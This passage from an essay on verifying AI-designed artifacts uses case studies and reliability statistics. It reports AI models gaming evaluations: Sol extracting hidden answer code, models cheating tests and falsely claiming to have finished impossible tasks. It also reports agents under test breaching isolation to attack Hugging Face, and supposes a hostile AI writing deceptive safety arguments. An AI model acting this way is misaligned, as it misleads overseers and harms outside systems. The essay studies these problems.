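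Csmith did find bugs elsewhere in CompCert. On one type of processor, an instruction had room for a 16-bit number, which cannot go below −32,768, but CompCert produced the instruction with −44,432. The formal description of the processor left out this limit, so the proof was valid, but for a processor with more room in its instructions than the real one. The next program in the chain rejected the number, so the bug did no harm.

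Later bugs were similar. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) mentions two instructions that overwrote some of the processor's temporary storage, an effect missing from their formal descriptions. According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), CompCert has had many orders of magnitude fewer bugs than ordinary compilers, and most of CompCert's bugs were in the unproven last step, which writes out the processor's instructions. The paper recommends that developers now focus on comparing the formal description of the instructions with what real processors do.

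In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington studied three distributed systems, which are programs that run on several computers and exchange messages. The developers of all three had proved them correct, but Fonseca's team found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong answers. Eleven were in the code that connected the proven part to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The team found none in the proven algorithms. In one system, data could become inconsistent when the network delivered the same message twice, which the developers had assumed in their proof would not happen.

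All these bugs were honest mistakes. An adversarial producer would have good reason to put a flaw in the same places, because the proof does not cover them.

### A circuit that used more than its wiring

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, had a computer program design a circuit to distinguish two tones, at 1,000 and 10,000 cycles a second. The circuit had to put out a steady five volts for one tone and zero for the other. The program could use 100 logic cells in one corner of a chip that software can rewire. It started with 50 random designs, tried each on the real chip, scored how well its output separated the tones, and bred new designs from the best ones. After a few thousand generations it had a circuit that did the job perfectly.

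Nobody could see how the circuit timed the tones. An engineer would normally use a clock, but Thompson had not provided one. Signals cross a cell in a few billionths of a second, yet the circuit was somehow measuring intervals about a hundred thousand times longer. Thompson then fixed cells at a constant value to see which ones mattered. Most did not, but a few affected the result even though no chain of connections led from them to the output. They presumably influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects, which designers of digital circuits take care to suppress.

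The circuit also depended on conditions that were not in the specification. It performed worse when Thompson loaded the same design into a different part of the chip, and it was reliable only within the temperature range of about ten degrees in which it had evolved.

A test was enough to show that this circuit did its job, at least on that chip and at that temperature. But an inspector who read the design as ordinary digital logic would have concluded that some of the cells did nothing, and could not have explained why the circuit worked or what else it might do. The program produced this design without any knowledge of physics or intention to surprise anyone, by keeping whatever improved the score.

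### A refrigerant that passed its safety tests

Some refrigerators used a cooling fluid with a serious hidden flaw. It replaced fluids used in the 1920s, including ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, which sometimes killed people when they leaked. In 1928 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues, working for General Motors, looked for a fluid that boiled at a suitable temperature and was neither poisonous nor flammable. They chose a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), a compound of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Guinea pigs breathed it without apparent harm, and in 1930 Midgley inhaled some in front of an audience of chemists and blew out a candle with it.

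CFCs met the specification, and they did make refrigerators safer. They are harmless to breathe because they react with almost nothing. For the same reason they survive in the air for decades, long enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off a chlorine atom. The atom then destroys ozone, the gas that shields life on the ground from most of that light, in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

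ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again after the second step, so a single atom can destroy around 100,000 ozone molecules. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out in 1974, 46 years after Midgley's team chose the fluid. A year earlier, James Lovelock and two colleagues had detected CFCs far out over the Atlantic and written that the compounds posed "no conceivable hazard". In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by roughly a third.

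Testing more guinea pigs would not have revealed the problem, because the damage happened many kilometres up in the atmosphere. A cautious chemist in 1928 could have asked where a gas that never breaks down ends up, but she could not have worked out the answer, because nobody published even a basic theory of how ozone forms until 1930. The CFC case is therefore a real example of the ignorance in Yudkowsky's air conditioner story.

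The CFC case also ended much better than Yudkowsky's argument predicts for AI. The damage built up slowly, governments agreed in 1987 to phase the chemicals down, and the ozone layer is recovering. Once Molina and Rowland described the mechanism, other scientists could test each part of it, as Christiano would expect, although manufacturers disputed the danger for years.

### AI-written code that passes its tests

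Developers already judge AI-written code against specifications, usually automated tests. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. The AI receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and passes if its change satisfies hidden tests.

For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, had four maintainers of three of these projects review 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so their standards were strict or inconsistent. METR scaled the AI's results to allow for this, and the share of problems where the AI passed the tests was still, on average, 24 percentage points higher than the share where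 the maintainers would have accepted its change. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the problem, so the tests specified the project's needs poorly. Others fixed it but had the side effect of breaking something else in the project. Many worked but were badly written, which the tests were not designed to measure. METR points out that the AI had no chance to revise its work after comments, as a human developer would, and that better prompting might remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was about half a year old when METR published the results.

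Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 of the 500 problems, all of which one of the company's models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of about 82 of these problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests looked for a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a programmer who fixed the problem but chose another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that nobody had asked for. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, while its tests covered three.

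METR had found that the tests rejected good work on only one of the 27 problems it checked for this. That is compatible with OpenAI's result, because OpenAI looked only at problems that its model often failed, and unfair tests are one cause of failure.

An AI can still pass an unfair test if it has memorized the answer. In one project, the tests required a setting that the description left out, and OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had memorized it from the project's release notes. The company switched to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew its support for that one too after finding flaws in roughly 30% of the tasks, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers write such tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests can be too strict for judging every possible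 solution.

An AI can also pass a test without doing the task. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time (its 50% time horizon). Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. By METR's definition, a model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

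| How METR treated the cheating | Sol's time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. But the largest is at least 23 times the smallest, and they differ only in whether METR asked how Sol had passed. A user who saw only the test results would believe that Sol could do jobs that take a person nearly seven working weeks. Even the lowest figure accounts for only the cheating that METR detected, so a model that hid its cheating better would get a higher score.

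### Proofs about the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking an AI's effects on the world as well as its outputs. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces either a proof that, according to the model, the AI's behaviour stays within the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not. For the weedkiller, the world model would have to include the river and the bees.

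Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. An uninterpretable simulator trained on data is near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. The model need not predict everything. For example, it could allow for a range of things a person might do, and the verifier would have to show that the AI's plan is safe for all of them.

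The model can also include the chance that it is wrong. Suppose this chance is at most ε at each step of a plan. If the verifier proves that n steps are safe according to the model, they are safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this minimum is about 90% if ε is 1 in 10,000, but about 37% if ε is 1 in 1,000, so a long plan needs an extremely reliable model.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody will have such models soon for the threats that matter most. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that software bugs would not cause a failure, but nobody had proved that the rover would land. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk in a Mars mission.

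Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson says scientists would need to simulate a human body for years to predict exactly what a new virus would do to people. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Scientists would also need detailed measurements of the body they were simulating. Even with a valid proof that a DNA-making machine was safe, its buyer would have to confirm that her machine matched the one in the proof, down to its circuits.

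A commenter on Dickson's article called this a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest narrower guarantees, such as a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. Agustín Martinez Suñe disputed Dickson's claim that the proposal requires a zero failure rate, since a specification can set an acceptable probability of harm. Both replies are fair, but a limit on the probability of harm still requires a good model, and the narrower guarantees cover only harms that someone has already identified.

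Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They answer that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. They add that an AI could be a serious danger only if it could make complicated plans that reliably work, and that this would mean sufficiently accurate models are possible. Even if they are right, this shows only that an AI could have such a model. If the AI wrote it down, people would have to check a description of biology far beyond their own knowledge, so the original problem would remain.

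CFCs are a useful test of the proposal. A world model from 1928 would not have included the reactions of chlorine with ozone, so the verifier could have accepted a proof that the gas was safe. If the model had recorded that nobody knew what happens to an unreactive gas over several decades, the verifier would not have approved it. That would have protected the ozone layer, but the same caution, applied consistently, would also have held back many harmless new substances, and it would hold back most of the transformative outputs people want from AI.

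Computer systems are a more promising place to start, because people design them and can choose designs that are easy to prove things about. One of the proposal's co-authors wants AI to produce secure software and hardware, along with proofs that attackers cannot break them. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who criticises the wider proposal in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, also welcomes verified software but doesn't think it can replace other work on AI safety.

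Even in computing, proving that a program will not harm other systems is harder than proving that it is protected from them. A programmer commenting on the dispute said he could prove that his code never runs two motors in opposite directions. But to prove that it never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database, he would need a description of every system it might contact, including the bugs that nobody has found. Similarly, even if the DNA machine provably refused every pathogen on a list, it would still make the strands in Soares's example unless somebody had known to list them.

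## When is testing an AI-designed artifact itself dangerous?

People who can't list every possible harm from an artifact in advance can still build it, use it and see what goes wrong. One reader of Carlsmith's essay thought this was usually enough. A company that hires a poor head of marketing eventually notices that it has no new customers. Code that an AI has rigged to pass its tests still doesn't work, which is why people complain about it.

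The reader imagined someone who gives an AI $100,000 and promises to reward it for turning the money into a billion dollars. She withdraws the billion, waits a year while lawyers and accountants look for fraud, and then gives the reward. She never has to understand the AI's decisions. The reader assumed that the AI could not yet steal the reward or manipulate her into giving it, and made exceptions for alignment research and for work such as designing a bridge, where failure comes late and is catastrophic.

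Four conditions can make an artifact an exception of this kind.

- It spreads by itself, so a small trial may not stay small.
- Its harm is irreversible.
- It has no faithful small-scale version, so people learn how it behaves only by using it in full.
- Its harm appears late, when people already depend on it.

An artifact being tested might do irreversible harm, spread beyond the test, or do its harm late. Testing may be tolerable when only one of these is true. A drug trial, for example, can do irreversible harm to a volunteer without endangering anyone else. Testing an artifact that both spreads and does its harm late is much more dangerous, because by the time people notice the harm they can no longer stop it.

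### Artifacts that spread by themselves

Before the first test of an atomic bomb, in New Mexico in July 1945, physicists had to consider whether it might set fire to the atmosphere. Edward Teller reportedly made calculations suggesting that the heat could start runaway nuclear fusion in the air, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. The physicists had to rely on calculation because a smaller explosion would not have been a safe test, as a self-sustaining reaction would not stop at the edge of the test site.

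In 1946, Los Alamos physicists wrote up a version of the argument that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Fusion can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains more energy from the reaction than it loses as radiation. Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, so the physicists exaggerated the danger by assuming that every close collision caused a reaction. The losses were still greater than the gains at every temperature, although at the highest temperatures they were only about 1.6 times as great. No bomb being considered then could heat enough air that much, and a further effect would cool a large volume of hot air. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and they had few measurements to support it.

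Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, said that physicists had ruled out ignition before the test. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* adds that Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether all life would end. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that igniting the oceans would require twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain, and a bomb that released the energy of 20 million megatons of TNT.

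By contrast, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, called for a halt to research aimed at creating mirror bacteria unless evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Many of the molecules in living things have a particular handedness, like a left or right glove. A mirror bacterium would be built from molecules of the opposite handedness, and many of the defences that control ordinary bacteria might not work against it.

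Some of the 38 authors had previously worked towards mirror cells, including recipients of a $3 million grant, awarded in 2019, to design, build and "safely deploy" them, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. The authors said in their article that they were at first sceptical of the danger, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). By many estimates, making a mirror bacterium is at least a decade away. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* gives an estimate of ten to thirty years and about $500 million. It also quotes David Relman, a Stanford University immunologist, who warns of "an ongoing risk of fatal infection" and widespread extinctions if the bacteria spread through the environment.

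The prediction could be wrong, since nobody has observed a mirror bacterium. But the most direct test would be to release one, and if the prediction is right, nobody could undo the release. Even a test in a sealed laboratory would require making the organism and relying on the seals to hold. Biologists can instead study individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce, but this would not show how a whole organism behaves outdoors.

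Researchers who hold back cannot guarantee that others will. Scientists writing for Think Global Health want governments to turn the recommendation into lasting policy, because a determined person would be hard to stop once the technology exists.

### Harm that people cannot undo

The physicists who designed the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb underestimated its explosive yield. They expected 4 to 8 megatons, but when the United States tested the bomb at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, it yielded 15. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the test as an example of experts getting a model wrong when they know that the stakes are high.

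The mistake concerned lithium in the bomb's fuel. Neutrons split lithium-6 to make tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and the designers had allowed for this. More than half of the lithium was lithium-7, which they had treated as almost inert. In the explosion, fast neutrons split that too:

n + ⁷Li → ³H + ⁴He + n

The reaction made extra tritium and left a neutron free to cause further reactions. Ord and colleagues attribute most of the explosion's energy to the neglected lithium-7.

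Radioactive fallout from the test reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. The people of Rongelap, an atoll to the east of the test site, left their homes, returned in 1957, and left again in 1985 because they feared the remaining contamination. The test revealed the designers' mistake, and they could correct their model afterwards, but nobody could collect the fallout.

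### When the small trial is misleading

Drug researchers try to avoid such surprises by starting with animals and small doses. In March 2006 six healthy men at a London hospital received TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat leukaemia and diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis by stimulating certain immune cells. Monkeys had tolerated a dose 500 times as large, so the researchers expected no serious effects. Within about 90 minutes the men were ill, and over the following hours their immune systems attacked their own organs. All six survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

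Researchers had chosen the monkeys because the antibody attaches to the same target in monkeys and people. They later found that the group of immune cells that caused the reaction carries this target in people but has lost it in the monkeys. Testing more monkeys would have given the same false reassurance.

The six men received the drug about ten minutes apart, so all of them had it in their bodies before the first became seriously ill. A British inquiry recommended leaving more time between volunteers and basing the first dose on the smallest amount likely to have any effect in people. Another company later restarted trials of the antibody at a thousandth of the 2006 dose, and volunteers tolerated it well. Longer gaps and a lower first dose would probably have exposed the danger with much less harm.

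### Harm that appears late

Some scientists have proposed cooling the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. We know the basic idea works because particles from Mount Pinatubo's 1991 eruption cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so. But we can't learn much from a single eruption about how decades of spraying would affect rainfall, crops or the ozone layer.

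In 2010 Alan Robock and colleagues argued that nobody could fully test the proposal to cool the Earth with sunlight-reflecting particles without deploying it. One reason is that new gas sprayed into an existing cloud of particles tends to make them larger, and larger particles reflect less sunlight for their weight and fall sooner. A small release into clean air would not show this effect, and a cloud large enough to show it would spread around the world.

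Small tests are also slow to give clear results because the weather varies from year to year. Suppose the world's average temperature varies randomly by about 0.1 °C a year. Averaging over n years reduces this variation to about 0.1/√n °C. If a test cools the world by 0.05 °C, the cooling is twice the remaining variation after 16 years. With half as much cooling, this takes 64 years. Rainfall in a single region varies much more, so the effects on farmers would take even longer to detect. Robock and colleagues thought a test large enough to give clear results within a decade could itself disrupt food production.

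Smaller experiments could still answer some questions. Harvard scientists planned to release a kilogram or two of particles from a balloon and study the chemistry nearby, but the university ended the project in 2024 before any release. People could also begin a deployment gradually and stop it, since the particles fall out of the stratosphere within a few years. But a sudden stop after decades of spraying would quickly bring back the suppressed warming.

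### When a calculation takes the place of a test

When a test is too dangerous, experts can try to calculate the risk instead. Ord and colleagues point out that such a calculation gives the probability of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the soundness of the argument. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Its readers think there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does. Then

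P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

The risk is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. About 99.9% of it comes from the possible flaw. Even if the experts refined their calculation until it gave one in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

Ord and colleagues think one in a thousand is, if anything, an optimistic estimate of the chance of a flaw. They cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Experts can use an inadequate theory, model the situation badly or make an arithmetic mistake. The Castle Bravo designers used a bad model. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used an inadequate theory to calculate from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew that radioactivity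 supplies extra heat.

Physicists made an error in a safety argument before they started a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Some people feared that the collisions might create a kind of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the chance of this below two in a billion for each year of operation. The analysis had about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues note that even a one in 10,000 chance of an error at each step gives about a 0.3% chance of at least one error overall.

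The safety case relied partly on cosmic rays having caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. They corrected the argument and calculated an even lower risk, below one in a trillion a year, so the flaw had not led people to underestimate the danger.

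Ord and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of disaster given a flaw is the hardest number to estimate. Their method applies where someone has described a way that the disaster could happen. They say it would not forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that a dropped pencil won't destroy the world, because there is no plausible way for the pencil to do so and not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster.

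Using several independent arguments reduces the risk from a flaw in any one of them. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong only one time in a million. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, a more powerful machine near Geneva, used this approach. Physicists argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate. They also argued that if such black holes were stable and dangerous, ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of the physicists behind the analysis, Michelangelo Mangano, mentioned a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. By Ord and colleagues' argument, the separate arguments add to people's confidence, but a figure that small adds almost nothing.

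The method assumes that mistakes are honest, since Ord and colleagues deliberately leave fraud aside. A misaligned AI could design a dangerous artifact and also write a convincing argument that it is safe, so the flawed argument and the disaster would occur together. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the AI is hostile, and a hostile AI's artifact would be disastrous half the time, the risk of disaster is at least one in 2,000, however small the figure in the AI's safety report. Asking the same AI for a second argument would not help much, because the errors in the two arguments would not be independent.

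### Testing AI-designed viruses on harmless bacteria

Researchers can sometimes avoid a dangerous test by choosing a safer artifact to build. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used two AI models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The models learn patterns in DNA much as chatbots learn patterns in text. Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* reported that other scientists had not yet reviewed the results when the team first released them in September 2025.

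Nobody can reliably tell by reading an AI-designed viral genome whether it will work, since a single changed letter can disable the virus. King and colleagues used software to discard unpromising designs, then made nearly 300 of the rest and tested them on bacteria. Only 16 produced working viruses, so the software could not replace the laboratory trial.

The researchers kept the trial safe mainly through their choice of what to build. They based the designs on ΦX174, a small bacteriophage that biologists have studied for decades, and chose a strain of the bacterium *E. coli* that does not cause disease. They worked at the biosafety level appropriate for these organisms and took extra precautions. The developers of Evo 2 had also excluded viruses that infect people, other animals and plants from the model's training data, as Homeland Security News Wire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of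 Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* explains.

The viruses still behaved in ways the researchers could not have foreseen. One worked with a protein from a distantly related virus, although earlier attempts to put that protein into ΦX174 had failed. When the team grew a mixture of the viruses with resistant bacteria, the viruses exchanged pieces of DNA and acquired a few new mutations. The ones that overcame the resistance were therefore combinations that the AI had not designed. This result was useful for treating infections, and the organisms were harmless. But it shows that an artifact that reproduces can change after people have checked its design.

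The phage experiment provides little evidence about the safety of viruses that infect people. *From prompts to genomes* notes that comparing a design with known sequences is less informative the more novel the design is, so functional tests and safety assessments matter more. According to Common Dreams' *Scientists Sound Alarm on AI-Generated Biological Viruses Amid Unregulated Industry*, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University warned in a commentary on the experiment that governance had not kept up with AI's ability to design viral genomes. IBTimes UK's *First AI to Design Brand New Viruses Leads Scientists to Warn* reported that they also cautioned against pursuing some kinds of virus at all.

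### How far can people make a test safe?

Testing in stages works when early harm is small, visible and similar to the harm that would follow at full scale. If TGN1412's developers had given it to one man at a very low dose and waited a day, they could have stopped before hurting five others. Staging would not have helped with CFCs, since a few thousand refrigerators would have leaked for years without a measurable effect on ozone. It is also of little use for an organism that can reproduce and spread, because a small release can become a large one.

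Simulation lets people try an artifact many times without building it, but people can simulate only the effects they know about. Google's engineers could test AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula on recorded workloads because those records captured most of what mattered. A simulation of Castle Bravo that treated lithium-7 as inert would have predicted the same wrong yield however often the designers ran it.

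Testing a harmless substitute is informative only where the substitute resembles the real artifact. The bacteriophages showed that AI can write a working genome. The monkeys resembled the volunteers in almost every way, but differed in the one group of cells that mattered. Testing a weak AI in place of a dangerous one has a similar problem, because the weak AI lacks the greater ability that makes the other one dangerous.

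Containment lets people test the real artifact, as long as the barrier holds. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. The test itself harmed an outside company, and this did not require the agents to have a plan to take over the world.

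An AI agent being tested can look for flaws in the software that confines it, whereas bacteria in a laboratory don't search the walls for weak points. The agents whose hacking skills developers most need to measure are also the most likely to find such flaws.

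## Can a track record or spot checks replace checking each output?

A company that uses an AI for a million tasks a year can't have experts examine every result, but it can have them examine a thousand. If all thousand are sound, the company may decide to rely on the rest. People reason similarly when they board a plane or go back to a surgeon with a good record.

### How much does a clean record prove?

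Suppose that a share p of an AI's outputs are flawed, and that people check n outputs, which they pick at random. Assume for now that a check always catches a flaw. Each check has a probability of 1 − p of finding nothing wrong, so the probability that all n find nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The borderline value satisfies

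(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If people check n randomly chosen outputs and find no flaws, then by the rule of three they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/n of all the outputs are flawed.

After a thousand clean checks, therefore, 3,000 outputs in a million could still be flawed. That is good enough for drafting letters to customers, where a company can apologize for an occasional bad letter. But suppose only one output in the million is flawed, and it causes a disaster. People who checked a thousand outputs would have about a 0.1% chance of catching it. For a 95% chance, they would have to check 950,000, which is almost as much work as checking them all.

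Clean checks are even weaker evidence when checkers miss flaws. If they miss a fraction m of flaws, the upper limit on the flaw rate after n clean checks rises to about 3/(n(1 − m)). The judges in Wen's experiment approved about 65% of one model's wrong answers. With judges like these, a thousand clean checks could still mean up to about 8,600 flawed outputs in a million. If nobody can recognise a flaw, m is 1 and no number of checks sets a limit.

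### Systems that must almost never fail

Engineers ran into this problem when they began using computers to fly aircraft. A flight computer may need to have only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in ten hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to confirm this by running the software until it failed. Testing one copy would take over a million years on average. Testing ten thousand copies at once would still take 114 years, and testers can rarely afford more than ten.

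Fixing each bug as it appears doesn't help enough, because frequent bugs appear first and the rare ones remain. In one program, the probability of failure on each input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to less than 0.001 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the standard. Waiting for the last one to appear would take about 340,000 years. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) mentions a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

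Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what an observer should expect after a period without failures. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a probability of

t₀/(t₀ + t)

of running for another t hours. After 1,000 clean hours, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. An observer who wants even odds on a billion hours must first watch for a billion hours. Engineers usually do know something in advance, such as how carefully a team designed the system. But if they want to claim a million hours after testing for a thousand, nearly all their confidence has to come from that earlier knowledge.

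A developer's record of past products is also limited evidence. If a method has succeeded all n times it was used, the same kind of reasoning gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will succeed next time. After ten successes, the next product still has an 8% chance of failing. Reducing that chance to one in a thousand takes 998 successes without a failure.

Self-driving cars are a more familiar example. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to cover about 275 million miles (3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸)) without a death to show that they were no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, that this would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If the cars sometimes killed people, measuring their death rate to within 20% would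 take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles in the six years to 2015.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises such estimates for using a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when there are few crashes. Kalra and Paddock use this approximation only where they expect more than 30 failures, and the figure of 275 million miles doesn't depend on it.

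Nobody would put a car on the road knowing only how far it had driven, so a contributor to the 2025 mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* prefers to ask how much the miles add to engineers' existing confidence. He still finds the simple calculation from miles alone useful as a best case, because it assumes that neither the car nor the roads change. A claim that fails even on that assumption is certainly too optimistic.

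A track record works much better for common failures. Reported injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so Kalra and Paddock thought a few million miles of driving would be enough to compare injury rates. A company can learn from ordinary use how often an AI makes bookkeeping errors, but not whether it would do something catastrophic once in a billion tasks.

Safety engineers have mostly avoided relying on such low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini describe British guidelines for nuclear power stations that barred planners from assuming that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further safety had to come from separate protection. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

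### Do the checked outputs resemble the others?

The rule of three applies only to outputs like the ones people checked. People can get a fair sample by picking at random from everything the AI produced, but not if some of those outputs are too hard to check.

In OpenAI's October manuscripts, 216 main results had no Lean proof. If the model wrote Lean proofs mainly for the easier results, those proofs are little evidence that the other 216 are right. Mathematicians could instead pick 30 of the 216 at random and work through every one, however long it took. If all 30 were right, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 20 of the 216 were wrong. This would still be much quicker than refereeing the whole collection. Random checks wouldn't work for philosophical arguments or long-term strategies, because extra effort may not settle whether they are right.

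An AI's record on easy tasks can be a poor guide to its behaviour on hard ones. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that models seem to cheat and overstate their results more as tasks get harder. It cites developers' reports on coding tasks that were impossible to complete, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Someone who had checked the models only on tasks they could do would probably have expected much less cheating and false reporting.

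Developers sometimes hope to train an AI on tasks they can check and then use it for tasks they can't. For example, they might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then ask it to design a new experiment that reveals whether another AI is honest. Bowkis and colleagues object that the training teaches the AI only what the existing tests measure. If those tests are bad at measuring honesty, accurate predictions are no evidence that the AI's own experiment works. People would have to judge the new experiment to find out whether the skill carried over, but they turned to the AI because they find such experiments hard to judge. A good enough theory of how skills carry over might solve this problem, but researchers don't have one yet.

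Engineers of conventional systems also have trouble deciding which past cases count. Littlewood and Strigini asked whether a team that had built automatic landing systems could apply its record to fly-by-wire controls, where a computer sits between the pilot and the wings. They knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two such projects are.

### Errors that occur together

A thousand checks may count as far fewer if errors come in groups. Suppose people check 100 outputs on each of ten topics, and that when the AI misunderstands a topic, all its outputs on that topic are wrong. The other 99 checks on each topic then add nothing to the first, so the thousand checks count as only ten. Even if every output passes, the AI could still be wrong about roughly a quarter of all topics.

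Engineers once hoped to avoid such shared errors by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the majority output. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. If all three fail on the same inputs, they fail together on one input in a million, so the extra versions don't help.

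John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when the teams have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a random tenth of those and never on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in a thousand. If the failures were independent, two given versions would fail together on one input in a million, but in this example they fail together on one in 10,000.

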